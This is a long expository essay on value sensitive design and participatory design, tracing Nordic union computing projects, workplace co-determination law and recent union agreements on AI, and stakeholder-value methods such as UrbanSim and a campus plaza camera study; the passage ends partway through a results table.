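# Value sensitive design and participatory design: methods for building human values into technology, and what they offer AI

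## The two traditions and the test applied to them

Value sensitive design (VSD) and participatory design (PD) are approaches to designing technology that serves the people it affects. PD began in the Nordic countries in the 1970s, when trade unions and computer scientists began to address the systems employers were bringing into factories and offices. VSD began in the United States in the 1990s among researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers to suit them. Practitioners have since applied both approaches in health care, energy and artificial intelligence.

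The two traditions have produced many methods. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019), the main book on VSD, describes 17, and *Surveying a Landscape of Ethics-Focused Design Methods* (Chivukula, Li and colleagues, 2023) collects 63 from across the design field. It is less clear whether these methods give the same results to anyone who uses them, as a procedure for load-testing a cable does, or depend on the user, as even excellent advice on chairing a meeting does. An AI company that wants its systems to leave towns, unions or professions able to run their own affairs needs to know whether the two traditions offer engineering methods it can borrow, or mainly a way of organising its projects.

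### The claim both traditions share

Designers in both traditions believe that a technical choice can serve some values at the expense of others, even when nobody on the team is thinking about values. Friedman, Kahn and Borning give an example from office software in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. Some systems that link colleagues by video transmit a clear picture of each room, which helps the group see who is in and what they are doing. Other systems blur the picture, which protects individual privacy. The choice of how sharp to make the image largely settles the trade-off between group awareness and privacy in every office that installs the system.

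Design does not settle everything, since people can hang a coat over a camera and a manager can forbid them to. Friedman and Hendry call their position interactional, meaning that people shape their tools and the tools in turn shape what people do. In one of their examples, US records of campaign contributions were open to the public, but people had to travel to a civic building to read them, which gave donors some privacy. As offices put these records online, the balance between transparency and privacy is shifting, although the records are no more public in law than before. A designer who looked only at the database or only at the statute would miss this change. Van de Poel (2024) claims in *Design for values* that a value designers build into a product is more likely to be realized when people use it.

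### Value sensitive design

VSD goes back to a 1992 paper in which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn compared the agency of people with that of machines and considered the implications for moral responsibility and the design of computer systems. The name appeared in print in 1996. In 1999 Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up a laboratory for the approach at the University of Washington. As Friedman and Hendry tell it, philosophers had by then clarified concepts such as privacy, and social scientists had documented what computers did to organisations, but neither group gave engineers much guidance. The communities that did offer guidance, including PD, focused on the workplace. The founders of VSD wanted an approach that could be used for any technology in any setting.

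They also wanted a broad notion of value. In 1997 Friedman wrote mainly of human welfare and justice. By 2006 the definition covered whatever a person or group considers important in life, including morning tea. Friedman and Hendry give the current working definition of a value as something that matters to people in their lives, "with a focus on ethics and morality".

Some philosophers find the definition too thin. Van de Poel points out that some people think it important to treat others differently according to race or gender, but this does not make discrimination valuable, so designers cannot simply adopt the values people express in interviews. Other critics suspect that the definition assumes everyone's values are fundamentally the same. Friedman and Hendry accept that both complaints are understandable but decline to settle the matter. Each project may choose its own ethical theory,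 as one researcher did in applying the ethics of care to hospital robots. This is a reasonable way to keep working while philosophers disagree, but two teams with the same interview transcripts and different ethical theories may end up with different products.

VSD consists of three kinds of investigation, which teams repeat and interleave. In a conceptual investigation, the team analyses the values at stake and identifies the people the technology affects, including direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who do not use it but feel its effects. In an empirical investigation, the team studies those people through interviews, surveys, experiments or other social science methods. In a technical investigation, the team examines how an existing product helps or hinders a value, or builds a better one.

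An early project on web browsers combined the three. Cookies are small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, but they also let companies track people who never agreed to it. Friedman, the computer scientist Edward Felten and their colleagues began by drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects to break informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then assessed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria over five years from 1995. The browsers came to offer more information about cookies and more options for declining them, but in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user.

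Guided by their conceptual analysis, the team then modified the Mozilla browser. Their changes included a sidebar that listed each cookie as it arrived. User trials during this work led them to revise the analysis by adding a criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent may stop noticing them or answer without thinking.

### Participatory design

The *International Handbook of Participatory Design* defines PD as the direct involvement of people in the co-design of the technologies they use. The field began with a stronger aim than this definition suggests. Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, trace it to the early 1970s, when computer professionals worked with the Norwegian metalworkers' union to give its members more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces. Projects with Swedish and Danish unions followed.

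Pelle Ehn, who took part in several of the projects, explains their political reasoning in *Scandinavian Design*. He starts from the democratic ideal that everyone should share equally in the decisions that concern their life, and observes that at work this right often remains a formality. Owners decide what to invest in, how to organise production and how closely to control each job, and a computer system can increase their power over all three. The researchers held that managers and workers had different interests, and they deliberately sided with the workers. They rejected the view that conflicts in a company are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up.

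PD also rests on an argument about skill. Ehn and his colleagues argued that much of what a typesetter or mechanic knows shows only in doing the work, so an analyst who collects requirements by interview will miss a good deal. Conventional systems analysts had assumed that a formal description could capture everything a skilled worker knows. The remedy was mutual learning, in which workers teach designers about the job and designers teach workers what is technically possible. Both have to happen before the two groups can design anything sensible together.

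In UTOPIA, a project with Nordic newspaper workers in the 1980s, this reasoning led to what the participants called the tool perspective. They held that a new computer program should extend workers' practical understanding of their tools and materials, as new tools in traditional crafts had done, and should leave skilled workers in control of how they work. Participation was thus both an end in itself and a means to better products, though managers could easily favor it only for the better products.

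### Where they differ

VSD starts from values and the designer's responsibility, whereas PD starts from people's right to decide. A scale that Tom Erickson of Apple proposed in 1994, reported by Kuhn and Winograd, shows the contrast most clearly. It measures participation by how directly users deal with the designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they consider, and how much control they have over the decisions. The early Nordic projects ranked high on all four. A VSD team can study its stakeholders closely for years and consider what they say carefully, yet still make every decision itself.

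VSD researchers have conceded the point. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) states in one section that theory and projects in VSD have "not directly addressed the issue of power", and that many projects assumed company policy or the law would support doing the right thing.

PD also had a gap, because it served people who already had an organisation to speak for them. It developed where unions were strong and the law gave them a say. A union that bargains over a newspaper's page layout represents the workers who do the layout, not the readers. VSD's category of indirect stakeholders is meant to include people like those readers.

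The two traditions have borrowed from each other. VSD researchers use workshop techniques from PD, and Iversen, Halskov and Leong (2010), in *Rekindling values in participatory design*, urged fellow PD researchers to put values back at the centre of their work. A single project can use both, but a team cannot assume that paying close attention to people's values gives them a vote.

### Neighbouring traditions

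Sociotechnical design is older than both value sensitive design and participatory design. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London developed it after the Second World War to fit machinery and the organisation of work to each other without making either worse. Its best-known method for computer systems is ETHICS, by Enid Mumford of Manchester Business School. A company using ETHICS sets objectives for both efficiency and job satisfaction, then picks the design that best meets both sets. In *The rise and decline of the ETHICS methodology of systems implementation*, Elbanna and Newman try to explain why the method became popular and then declined.

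In user-centred design, now common in the software industry, designers study users and test products with them, mostly to make the products usable. The designers normally still make the decisions. Values in Design refers to work by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, the game designer Mary Flanagan and others. It is closely related to VSD, and Nissenbaum wrote an early paper with Friedman on bias in computer systems. At Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, Jeroen van den Hoven, van de Poel and colleagues work under the name Design for Values. Van de Poel uses the term to cover VSD, privacy by design and similar approaches, with the emphasis on values that people have moral reason to hold.

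### A test for engineering practice

Four conditions mark out a transferable engineering practice:

1. Someone has written the procedure down in steps that a newcomer can follow.
2. Different teams that follow it on the same problem reach similar results.
3. It includes a check that the product can fail.
4. It works outside the place where its inventors developed it.

A process, by contrast, is a series of steps that a team carries out without a check on the result. A browser company could tell its staff to list everyone cookies affect, interview a dozen of them and discuss privacy at each project meeting. The staff could do all of this conscientiously and still ship a browser that accepts every cookie without telling the user. If the company instead required that a fresh installation store no tracking cookie until the user has agreed, a tester could install the browser, open a page and check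 whether it had stored one. Anyone who repeats the test should get the same result, and the browsers of 1999 would have failed it.

Process still has value, because a check is only as good as the understanding behind it. A browser could pass the test by pestering people with requests until they click on anything, a danger the Mozilla team recognised through trials with its own designs.

It is largely fair to hold VSD to such a standard, because its founders have asked for something close to it. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) want human values to stand beside reliability, efficiency and correctness as criteria by which people can call a system poor and its designers negligent. Calling a designer negligent requires some idea of what failure looks like. Friedman and Hendry also list developing methods that transfer readily from one situation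 to another as one of their two hard problems. The case is weaker for PD, because if people have a right to take part in decisions, they have it whether or not participation yields the same product twice.

A written procedure is the easiest condition to meet, since both traditions have published a great deal. Similar results are harder to achieve. Chivukula and colleagues cite the design scholar Nigel Cross's old definition of design methods as step-by-step, teachable and repeatable. They then report research which found that designers mostly pick and adapt methods to suit the occasion, so the outcome depends on the designer's judgement. The 2017 survey of VSD methods similarly acknowledges that an expert will probably use a method differently from a novice. In *Values and Ethics in Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of thirty years of research, Shilton (2018) describes the resulting practices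 as "almost artisanal".

VSD was late to develop checks that a product can fail. Many people in the 1990s thought that engineers could not design for values at all, and the founders answered with proof-of-concept projects such as the cookie work, where the finished artefact was the evidence. These projects were a sensible reply because they showed that designing for values was possible, but they did not show how often it succeeds or whether another approach would have done as well. The 2021 list of grand challenges still includes the question of what should count as evidence of success and failure.

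Evidence that a method has been used beyond its place of origin also needs careful interpretation. Around 2000 the Seattle group decided not to specialise in any one value, technology or population, and its projects have ranged from heart implants to information systems for international justice. This range is good evidence of breadth, but one experienced laboratory did much of the work. Independent use is more informative, as when researchers in Finland applied VSD to whether solar panels could go on the roof of a listed building. Sociotechnical design gives reason for caution. Baxter notes in *Socio-technical Systems* that many of its methods reflected the time and place in which they were developed and did not always transfer to other settings, and that the field never agreed on criteria for success.

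### Collective agency

Collective agency is a group's ability to make shared decisions about its future and carry them out. The group might be a workforce, a town, a profession or a people. Collective agency is among the hardest values to turn into a design requirement.

Most values in the VSD literature apply to one person at a time. Friedman and Hendry reprint a list of thirteen values that often arise in system design, including privacy, autonomy, trust and informed consent. They warn that no such list is complete, and this one omits collective agency, a group's capacity to govern itself. Collective agency is harder to test than consent to a cookie, because a tester can watch one user consent on one screen but can't observe a group governing itself in a single moment.

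A designer can't find it by adding up individual experiences either. In the 1970s Volvo replaced the assembly line with teams at its car plant in Kalmar, Sweden, and Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, counts this as part of a major breakthrough. Ehn describes the same plant as an experiment in which democracy was never an aim. In his account, the employers' programme of that period gave groups more independence on the shop floor but left the hierarchy above them untouched, and so strengthened management's overall control. Both descriptions can be true. Workers at such a plant might report very high job satisfaction in a survey, yet have no more say than before over what the company did next.

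Carrying out a decision also takes organisation, which a product cannot supply. Ehn draws on the Norwegian sociologist Sverre Lysgaard, who in 1961 described the "workers' collective", the informal solidarity of people who share a workplace and its troubles. It shields individuals from pressure, but it has no formal power and can only react to what management does. A union can make a plan and pursue it. But unions have their own hierarchies, and the interests of skilled and unskilled members, or of men and women, clash, so a claim about "what the group wants" may hide a dispute.

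It is also hard to say what to ask for. Ehn reports the researcher Åke Sandberg's distinction between bargaining over wages and hours, where unions have clear, often numerical demands and negotiate in short rounds, and bargaining over technology, where the aims are vague, the demands are hard to measure and the design work takes years. A team can write checkable requirements for some of the preconditions, for instance that a group's representatives can see how a system works and can have it changed or switched off. Whether the group ever decides anything with those powers depends on people and institutions outside the team's control, and may take years to become clear.

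## Settling who decides before design begins

A project should settle who may decide what before design begins, because people who join later inherit the decisions already made. In the Nordic union projects of the 1970s, organisers wanted workers to have knowledge and bargaining rights first, and mostly left the design of new systems to later projects.

### The Nordic union projects

In 1970 the annual meeting of the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union, then the country's largest union, called for a study of how computers would affect its members' work. The project ran from January 1971 to the spring of 1973. Norwegian employers and unions had done joint research before, but *The Trade Unions* (Nygaard and Bergo, 1975) describes this as the first major research project in Norway that a union ran without the employers. The state funded it. Kristen Nygaard, the computer scientist who led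 the project, recalled that the research council had been warned that refusing to fund it would look odd and that many members of parliament would want to know the reasons.

Local union clubs formed study groups that examined the systems in their own plants, with researchers as advisers. Nygaard's team came to count as results only what the union did because of the project. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, list the products as technology agreements, textbooks and vocational courses. The agreements proved the most durable. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers signed a data agreement, a contract on how companies may introduce computer systems. It required employers to explain planned systems early and in plain language, and it let workers elect a "data shop steward", a union representative for computing who had access to the documents.

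The Swedish project DEMOS ran from 1975 to 1979 and worked with local unions at a newspaper, a locomotive repair shop, a metal factory and a department store. Because management held most of the power, the project's researchers proposed a model of negotiation in which the union investigates a planned system on its own and forms its demands before bargaining.

DUE, a Danish project that ran from 1977 to 1980, put more of its effort into teaching. According to *Creating Conditions for Participation* (Bødker, 1996), its one-week course ran for about 13 years and drew up to 500 union members a year. Participants spent much of the week in groups, planning what their own local union would do next.

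The separate study group is the part of this work that another team could most easily copy. Kraft and Bansler (1992) explain in *The Collective Resource Approach* that management often picks the employees who sit on a project group, and that even union representatives can become "hostages" who share responsibility for the outcome without having influenced it. The researchers therefore advised unions to join a management project only if they also set up their own group, with union members and usually an outside consultant. This group does its own research and keeps the membership informed, so that its negotiators have the members' support. The work takes a great deal of time, and few local unions could manage it without help from the national union.

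### What the law adds

Norway put part of this programme into law. Section 12 of the Working Environment Act of 1977 required employers to keep workers and their representatives informed about the systems used to plan and carry out work, and about planned changes to them. Employers also had to give workers enough training and let them take part in designing the systems. The 2005 Act that replaced it keeps these duties. Bjerknes and Bratteteig trace the 1977 Act to the earlier joint programme of unions and employers, through which workers had also gained seats on company boards.

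Sweden's Co-determination Act, in force since 1977, requires an employer who plans an important change to negotiate with the local union before deciding, and normally to wait until the talks are over. If the local talks fail, the union can take the matter to the national level. After that, the employer may go ahead. The union can veto some uses of outside contractors, but it has no general veto over technology.

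Danish employers had conceded less. According to Kraft and Bansler, the national Agreement of Collaboration required employers to notify employees of pending changes and hear their response, but employers could then make any change that the law and existing contracts allowed. Workers could not strike over these changes, because strikes were forbidden while a collective agreement was in force.

German law goes further on technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the consent of the works council, the body employees elect in a company, before introducing such technology. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides. A works council can therefore delay a time-tracking system that a Danish union could only comment on.

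### Three arenas

In *Mapping Actors and Agendas* (1996), Johannes Gärtner and Ina Wagner distinguish three arenas in which people make decisions about workplace systems: the single project, the company, and the national arena of law and general agreements. In each arena, people can settle matters that they cannot settle in the others.

Only the project's participants can settle how a tool should fit a particular job, because they include the people who know the job. The company decides whether to buy the tool, how many people will work with it, and whether participants get time off from their normal duties. It also decides on shared infrastructure, which limits what later projects can build. National law can give workers rights that a single employer cannot withdraw, such as the right to negotiate before a decision, and can specify who breaks a deadlock.

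In a Danish project of the early 1990s, the research team worked well in one arena and neglected the next. Bødker and her colleagues worked with 40 to 50 people at the Aarhus branch of the national labour inspectorate. Inspectors and secretaries tried out prototypes, and the researchers wrote a technology proposal on the branch's behalf. Headquarters then decided to buy different equipment from the kind the researchers had hoped to prototype on, and the researchers considered giving up. They carried on as consultants, sometimes speaking for employees and sometimes advising management. This worked while everyone trusted them, but at the end of 1991 a new manager arrived who did not. Bødker writes that a clearer definition of roles and interests would have helped at that point. The branch's cooperation committee of managers and employee representatives could have provided one, but it stayed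 passive apart from consultations on matters such as who should take part.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig drew a similar lesson from a Norwegian project on redesigning existing systems. They concluded that contracts should regulate development work so that each group of stakeholders has a voice, whoever runs the project. They also describe a level between the company and the nation, where several organisations act together, such as local authorities that buy from the same software house. Fifty towns acting together may have much more influence over a supplier than one town does. In their judgement, the Norwegian metalworkers succeeded because they combined local action with a national strategy, which projects that use only workshop techniques lack.

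### Grading a project on Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in city programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. The ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials stage participation to win people over or correct their attitudes. The next three, which Arnstein called tokenism, are informing, consultation and placation, in which people hear, speak, or sit on a committee that others can overrule. Citizens first gain power at the sixth rung, partnership, where both sides must agree. Above it are delegated power, where citizens have the final say over a defined matter, and citizen control, where they run the programme.

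To place a project on the ladder, a team can ask who sets the agenda, who can veto a proposal and who can stop the project. The team should ask this about each important decision, because a single grade for the whole project would hide the differences between them. For example, a project may let nurses settle the layout of a form while the hospital alone decides whether to replace half the nurses. The answers should come from a contract, a law or meeting minutes. How consulted people felt is also worth knowing, but it doesn't show who had the power to decide.

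| Arrangement, for the decision to introduce a system | Who sets the agenda | Can workers veto? | Who can stop it | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish Agreement of Collaboration, around 1992 | Employer | No | Employer | Informing or consultation |
| Swedish Co-determination Act | Employer, but the union must get talks first | No, but it can delay the decision | Employer | Consultation |
| Aarhus labour inspectorate project | Researchers, staff and local managers | No | Management and headquarters | Placation |
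| German law on monitoring technology | Employer | Yes, unless the conciliation committee overrules it | Works council or employer | Partnership |

These grades are approximate. Swedish unions can make delay expensive, so they have more influence than the word "consultation" suggests, and a works council without expert help may sign whatever it is offered. Arnstein herself thought that a ladder describing real programmes might need 150 rungs.

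She also warned that neither the powerful nor the powerless form a single bloc. Bjerknes and Bratteteig make this objection to UTOPIA, the newspaper project, in which graphic workers had considerable control over the design. One of the project's reports discussed how new technology might improve the jobs of the women who typed up the journalists' text, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little trace of this in the work agreements that followed. A project can therefore rank much lower on the ladder for some workers than for others.

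### Did the union projects change workplaces?

By the early 1990s, American researchers were enthusiastically adopting the Nordic methods. Philip Kraft, an American sociologist, and Jørgen Bansler, a Danish computer scientist, told them in 1992 that the approach had not had a major effect on daily practice in Scandinavian workplaces, and that neither employers nor national unions had widely accepted it.

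Kraft and Bansler relied largely on Danish research. A study of four companies found that local unions mostly tried to stop or slow new technology and worried almost entirely about the number of jobs. Another review found that unions lacked time and knowledge, that one or two enthusiasts often did the work, and that local representatives could not tell when management was making decisions. Kraft and Bansler also pointed to UTOPIA, where the newspaper that tested the system bought the technology but refused the new organisation of work meant to go with it.

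In their explanation, Nordic unions had influence because the national union federations cooperated closely with the employers' federations. A local union that drew up its own technology plans threatened that cooperation, so the union federations had reason to keep their distance.

Morten Kyng, who had worked on both DUE and UTOPIA, replied for the researchers in *Collective Resources Meets Puritanism* (1994). Judging by Bansler and Kraft's rejoinder in the same volume, *Privilege and Invisibility in the New Work Order* (1994), he accused them of misrepresenting the research and offering opinion without evidence, and argued that the approach had moved on and that its founders had always known its limits. As proof he quoted a 1987 text in which he and Pelle Ehn admitted that a local union "cannot really compete with management". Bansler and Kraft answered that the same passage opens by calling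 the strategy "workable and most useful", and that caution in 1987 was little evidence of what American audiences had heard around 1980.

The evidence mostly supports the critics' claims about everyday practice, which they based on published studies. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who came from the participatory design tradition, also concluded that user participation had done little for democracy in working life, although it may have strengthened workers' control of their own jobs. The evidence consists of case studies and reviews, most of them Danish, and none compares workplaces that had union study groups with similar workplaces without them.

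In 1994 Kraft and Bansler conceded that governments had paid for the early projects. They had earlier written that the national union federations paid, and cut the funds when they saw what they were supporting. But their account of the politics behind the grants was largely accurate. Kyng had told Bansler in an interview that the Danish technology council disliked the DUE application and approved it after the union federation made it known that the council's membership would otherwise change. Ehn told him that the Swedish federation had turned critical by the end of DEMOS and gave UTOPIA only lukewarm support.

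The critics also said that researchers had shifted their attention from power to design technique, and Kyng's own writing supports this. *Users and computers* (Kyng, 1996) says that the question of whose interests a project supports "often seems to be lost" in the participatory design work of the time. *Bridging the Gap Between Politics and Techniques* (Kyng, 2010) notes that most projects since the early 1990s had no union partner and that researchers had taken over the job of protecting users' interests. Kyng thought such projects could still produce better systems for both staff and managers, but that users could be less sure of benefiting where interests conflict and no union is active.

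Kyng is more convincing about lasting effects beyond the single workplace. Thousands of union members may have taken the DUE course, which would be evidence against the idea that unions ignored the work. Bjerknes and Bratteteig say all the early projects contributed to laws and agreements that still governed computers at work in 1994. Those rules mostly gave workers a right to be told about a system and discuss it. The projects seem to have changed how workplaces introduced technology much more than which technology they introduced.

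The two sides also disagreed about exporting participatory design. Around 90 per cent of private-sector workers in the Nordic countries belonged to unions at the time, against roughly 12 to 15 per cent in the United States. Bansler and Kraft predicted that American managers would adopt the workshop techniques that raised output but not the bargaining rights. This matters for any claim that participatory design transfers, because a team anywhere can copy a workshop while a right to negotiate has to come from a law or a contract.

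### Power in value sensitive design

VSD has no equivalent of the data agreement, and its usual procedure does not settle what happens if the company paying for the work dislikes what the stakeholders value. Friedman and Hendry say it is an open question how best to account for power.

*Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues, 2021) shows that the design team may also lack power, defined as the ability to bring about a design decision even against resistance. The paper examines products that depend on somebody else's platform. In 2017 Apple stopped iPhone apps from reading the hardware addresses of connected devices, because some apps had used them to work out where people were. The change protected privacy but also disabled apps that needed the addresses for legitimate network tools. Their developers could not try another way of protecting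 privacy that kept the tools working. An app maker can always collect less data, but for most purposes Apple decides what privacy means on its platform. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that developers in this position can hardly apply VSD meaningfully.

The power to decide can also be spread among many people. After a thief took about $55 million from a fund on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, its core developers wrote an update that undid the theft. They put the community's trust above the principle that nobody can alter the ledger. But the people running the computers decided whether to install the update. Most did, and a minority refused and kept the old ledger going as a separate currency.

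From such cases Jacobs and colleagues derive four things a VSD team should establish:

- how centralised the surrounding system is
- whether the team is building its core or something at the edge
- whether others can block a choice beforehand or undo it after release
- which of the three investigations (conceptual, empirical or technical) their power affects

In response, Jacobs and colleagues propose that a team with a choice of platform treat that choice as a decision about values and keep watching for changes after launch, which few VSD projects do. They also suggest that developers band together to press a platform owner for better rules, and that the owner apply VSD to the rules and interfaces it sets for everyone else. For monopolies and long-term monitoring, Jacobs and colleagues look to regulators and to laws such as the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which was then a proposal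 and is now in force.

These steps are sensible, but most of them take place outside the design project. They help a team see who can overrule it, but do less for the stakeholders it interviews, who still have no vote. To give them one, VSD would need something like the union tradition's written rights, with a named body that has the power to refuse.

### Agreements on workplace AI

Unions have begun to negotiate such rights over the use of AI, some stronger than others. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the agreement that followed, which ran until May 2026, studios could not treat AI output as literary material, so they could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios had to tell writers when material they gave them was AI-generated, and could not require writers to use AI software. Writers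 could use it if the company consented. The agreement did not stop studios from training models on scripts. The union only reserved the right to argue that this was unlawful or breached its contract.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, also on strike that year, won a rule that a studio needs a performer's consent, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use, before creating a digital replica of them. Each performer can therefore veto a replica, but they make that decision alone and may find it hard to refuse when a role depends on their consent.

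Other agreements mainly require the employer to give notice and hold talks. In December 2023, Microsoft and the union at its games subsidiary ZeniMax agreed that the company would tell the union when its use of AI might affect members' work, and would bargain over the effects on request. The company still decides whether to introduce the system. This arrangement is a little above consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

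Even a duty to give notice can constrain a company if an outsider can enforce it. The journalists' union at Politico had a contract requiring 60 days' notice of technology that would materially affect its members' jobs, and human oversight where AI was used to gather news. In late 2025 an arbitrator found that Politico had broken these terms with two AI products, one of which published live summaries of political events. Unlike these terms, a general commitment to responsible AI sets no test that an employer can be found to have failed.

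German works councils start with a stronger right, a veto over technology that can monitor employees, but its scope can be narrow. In January 2024 the labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT. The veto did not apply because employees used ChatGPT in a browser through their own private accounts, so the employer received no data it could use to monitor them. It would probably apply if a company installed its own version and logged what each employee typed. The council had no comparable veto over software that might change or replace employees' work.

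### Signs that participants have no real influence

Many of the signs that employees have little say are visible in a project's paperwork. If the system was ordered before the first meeting with employees, they are there to help introduce it, even if they were invited to do more. It is also a bad sign if management chose the participants and those participants have no way of reporting back to the people they supposedly represent. Bødker describes users in this position as trapped, because the project treats their words as what "the users" want, although their colleagues have never backed them.

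Time and money also affect how much say participants have. They often do project work on top of their normal workload, with no time or money to learn about the technology. Many cannot set up their own inquiry or even call a meeting of colleagues during working hours. As a result, the only account they have of what is possible comes from the designers.

Another sign is that nobody can say when a decision will be made or who will make it, so objections always come too early or too late. The minutes may record many comments from employees but no proposal that management changed or dropped because of them. If participants ask what would happen if they all said no and are told the project would continue as planned, they are being consulted at most.

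## Finding the people affected and learning what they value

The researchers in the Nordic union projects knew they were working for the unions' members. A VSD team usually starts from a technology and has to work out whom that technology will affect. The team then has to learn what those people value, without mistaking the designers' values for theirs.

### Listing the stakeholders

The team first lists the users, or direct stakeholders, and then as many groups of indirect stakeholders as it can think of. For each group, it writes down the likely benefits and harms and the values they involve. Sometimes the value is obvious, as when the harm is an invasion of privacy. One effect can also involve several values. A companion robot, for example, may improve someone's psychological welfare but also raises questions of accountability and identity. The team then checks and corrects its list through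 interviews or fieldwork.

Indirect stakeholders are easy to overlook. Friedman and colleagues observe that designers of computerised medical records often planned for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, but gave too little thought to patients' privacy. In a later project on a phone app for bus passengers, researchers used stakeholder analysis to identify bus drivers as important indirect stakeholders.

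A stakeholder group is defined by a role, and one person can have several roles. An urban planner who uses software to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder, and also an indirect one if they live in the region. In a study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, researchers asked participants to answer first as a parent who used the app, then as a parent whose child's friend was monitored by someone else. The team needs representatives or advocates for groups that may be unable to speak for themselves, such as young children.

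Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so the list has no natural end. As a rule of thumb, Friedman and colleagues give priority to groups that the technology affects strongly, particularly where a moral issue arises, and to large groups that it affects somewhat. But this rule gives no way to compare ten people who suffer badly with ten thousand who suffer a little. The team should explain why it included each group and left others out. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 survey of methods that the field still needs better ways to prioritise indirect stakeholders, and especially to justify setting some aside.

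### Separating the sources of values: UrbanSim

In value source analysis, a team distinguishes between the values the project has openly committed to, the designers' personal values and the stakeholders' values. The UrbanSim project shows why the distinction matters. UrbanSim is a computer simulation that predicts how a region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies, such as building a railway or limiting where the city can expand. Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and their colleagues built it for planners and others involved in such decisions.

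These people disagree strongly. Some want walkable neighbourhoods or open space, while others want room for business, strong property rights or less government intervention. The designers leaned towards protecting the environment. They could have biased the debate without falsifying anything, for instance by measuring the loss of farmland in detail and the growth in jobs only roughly.

The team committed the project to fairness, accountability and support for democracy, but treated environmental protection as one stakeholder value among others, such as economic development. It held periodic design reviews to make sure the project stayed even-handed. Users could choose from a large set of economic, environmental and social indicators, such as the area of rural land converted to urban use each year, and compare policies on the ones they cared about.

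Keeping this promise required a detailed map, because journeys on foot need a finer map to simulate than journeys by car. A coarse model would have favoured driving, whatever its designers intended. To be accountable, the team also published the source code and tested the model against history. Using 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, they predicted where jobs would be in 1994. The predictions had a correlation of 0.917 with the actual pattern, allowing for errors of one 150-metre grid cell.

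Separating the three sources gave the designers a standard that others could hold them to. The project still wasn't neutral, because even-handedness is itself a value that people can dispute. Someone who thinks environmental damage should override other concerns might object to a tool that presents preventing it as one preference among many.

### Ways to learn what people value

Interviews work well when there is an existing technology or a definite proposal to discuss. The interviewer asks whether a feature is "all right or not all right", and then asks why. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an older person who dislikes a video system that lets relatives check on them at home. The person doesn't mind the family knowing that they have visitors, but doesn't want the family to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, the person explains that they may have a new friend, who is none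 of the family's business. The interviewer learns that the objection is about privacy without having used the word.

Friedman and colleagues recommend concrete cases like this because people often can't define the concepts they use. An interviewer can also vary one detail of a case at a time. In a study of online public records, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with searches by state, city, neighbourhood or home address. The answers can show at what point more detail becomes a problem.

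Value scenarios are short stories about a technology in use. They are useful for exploring effects that appear only after many people have adopted it. Czeskis and colleagues wrote roughly 20 of them before interviewing parents and teenagers about monitoring apps. In one, a father secretly installs tracking software on his son's phone after a colleague tells him that parents who don't use it are negligent. He also learns a lot about his son's best friend, whose parents don't know this is happening. The story draws attention to the friend as an indirect stakeholder, and to how the app might change what people expect of a good parent.

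Designers can write stories only about what they imagine, so asking stakeholders to write their own is often worthwhile. Woelfer and her colleagues asked homeless young people how a mobile phone might keep someone like them safe. One wrote about recording police harassment. Another doubted that phones helped at all, because calling the police about a crime could lead to a beating later.

Sketching helps people express ideas they find hard to put into words. Participants in a browser study drew what they understood by a secure connection. One drew information encrypted on its way across the web, while another drew a protective boundary around a place. Woelfer's participants marked safe and unsafe areas on a map of their neighbourhood.

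Envisioning Cards suit a team that wants to start the discussion quickly. The 32 cards cover stakeholders, time, values and how widely a technology spreads, and each has a picture on one side and a design exercise on the other. Participants in one professional workshop used them to consider software that learns which kinds of persuasion work on each person. The cards can remind a team to think about people who aren't present, but the team still has to find out what those people think.

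### The camera over the plaza

In the best-documented early use of these methods, researchers at the University of Washington studied whether a large screen showing a live outdoor view could give office workers some of the benefits of a real window. They put a high-definition camera on top of a campus building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the picture on a 50-inch screen in an office below. Besides the office worker, who was the direct stakeholder, the researchers also considered the people filmed crossing the plaza. Most studies of a new display would have ignored these indirect stakeholders.

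For *The Watcher and the Watched* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 750 of these passers-by. Slightly more than half were surprised to learn that their image was on a screen in somebody's office, but only 22% said this violated their privacy. The researchers then described seven places where the live picture might appear, from an office in the building to millions of homes around the world, and asked whether each was all right. Only 45% accepted all seven, so Kahn says in *When it comes to privacy gender matters* (2006), the University of Washington's summary for the public, that 55% had some concern. If the researchers had asked only about privacy violations, they would have found less than half as much concern.

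The researchers also interviewed 120 people in four groups of 30, each with equal numbers of men and women. One group was on the plaza, and another sat in the office watching the screen. The other two sat in the same office without the screen, facing either the real window or a closed curtain, and had to imagine the screen. The table compares the people watching the screen with the people on the plaza.

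| Share who said "not all right" | Men at the screen | Women at the screen | Men on the plaza | Women on the plaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live picture in a windowless office in the building | 0% | 27% | 13% | 29% |
| In an apartment half a mile away | 0% | 53% | 21% | 47% |
| In an apartment in Tokyo | 0% | 53% | 27% | 50% |
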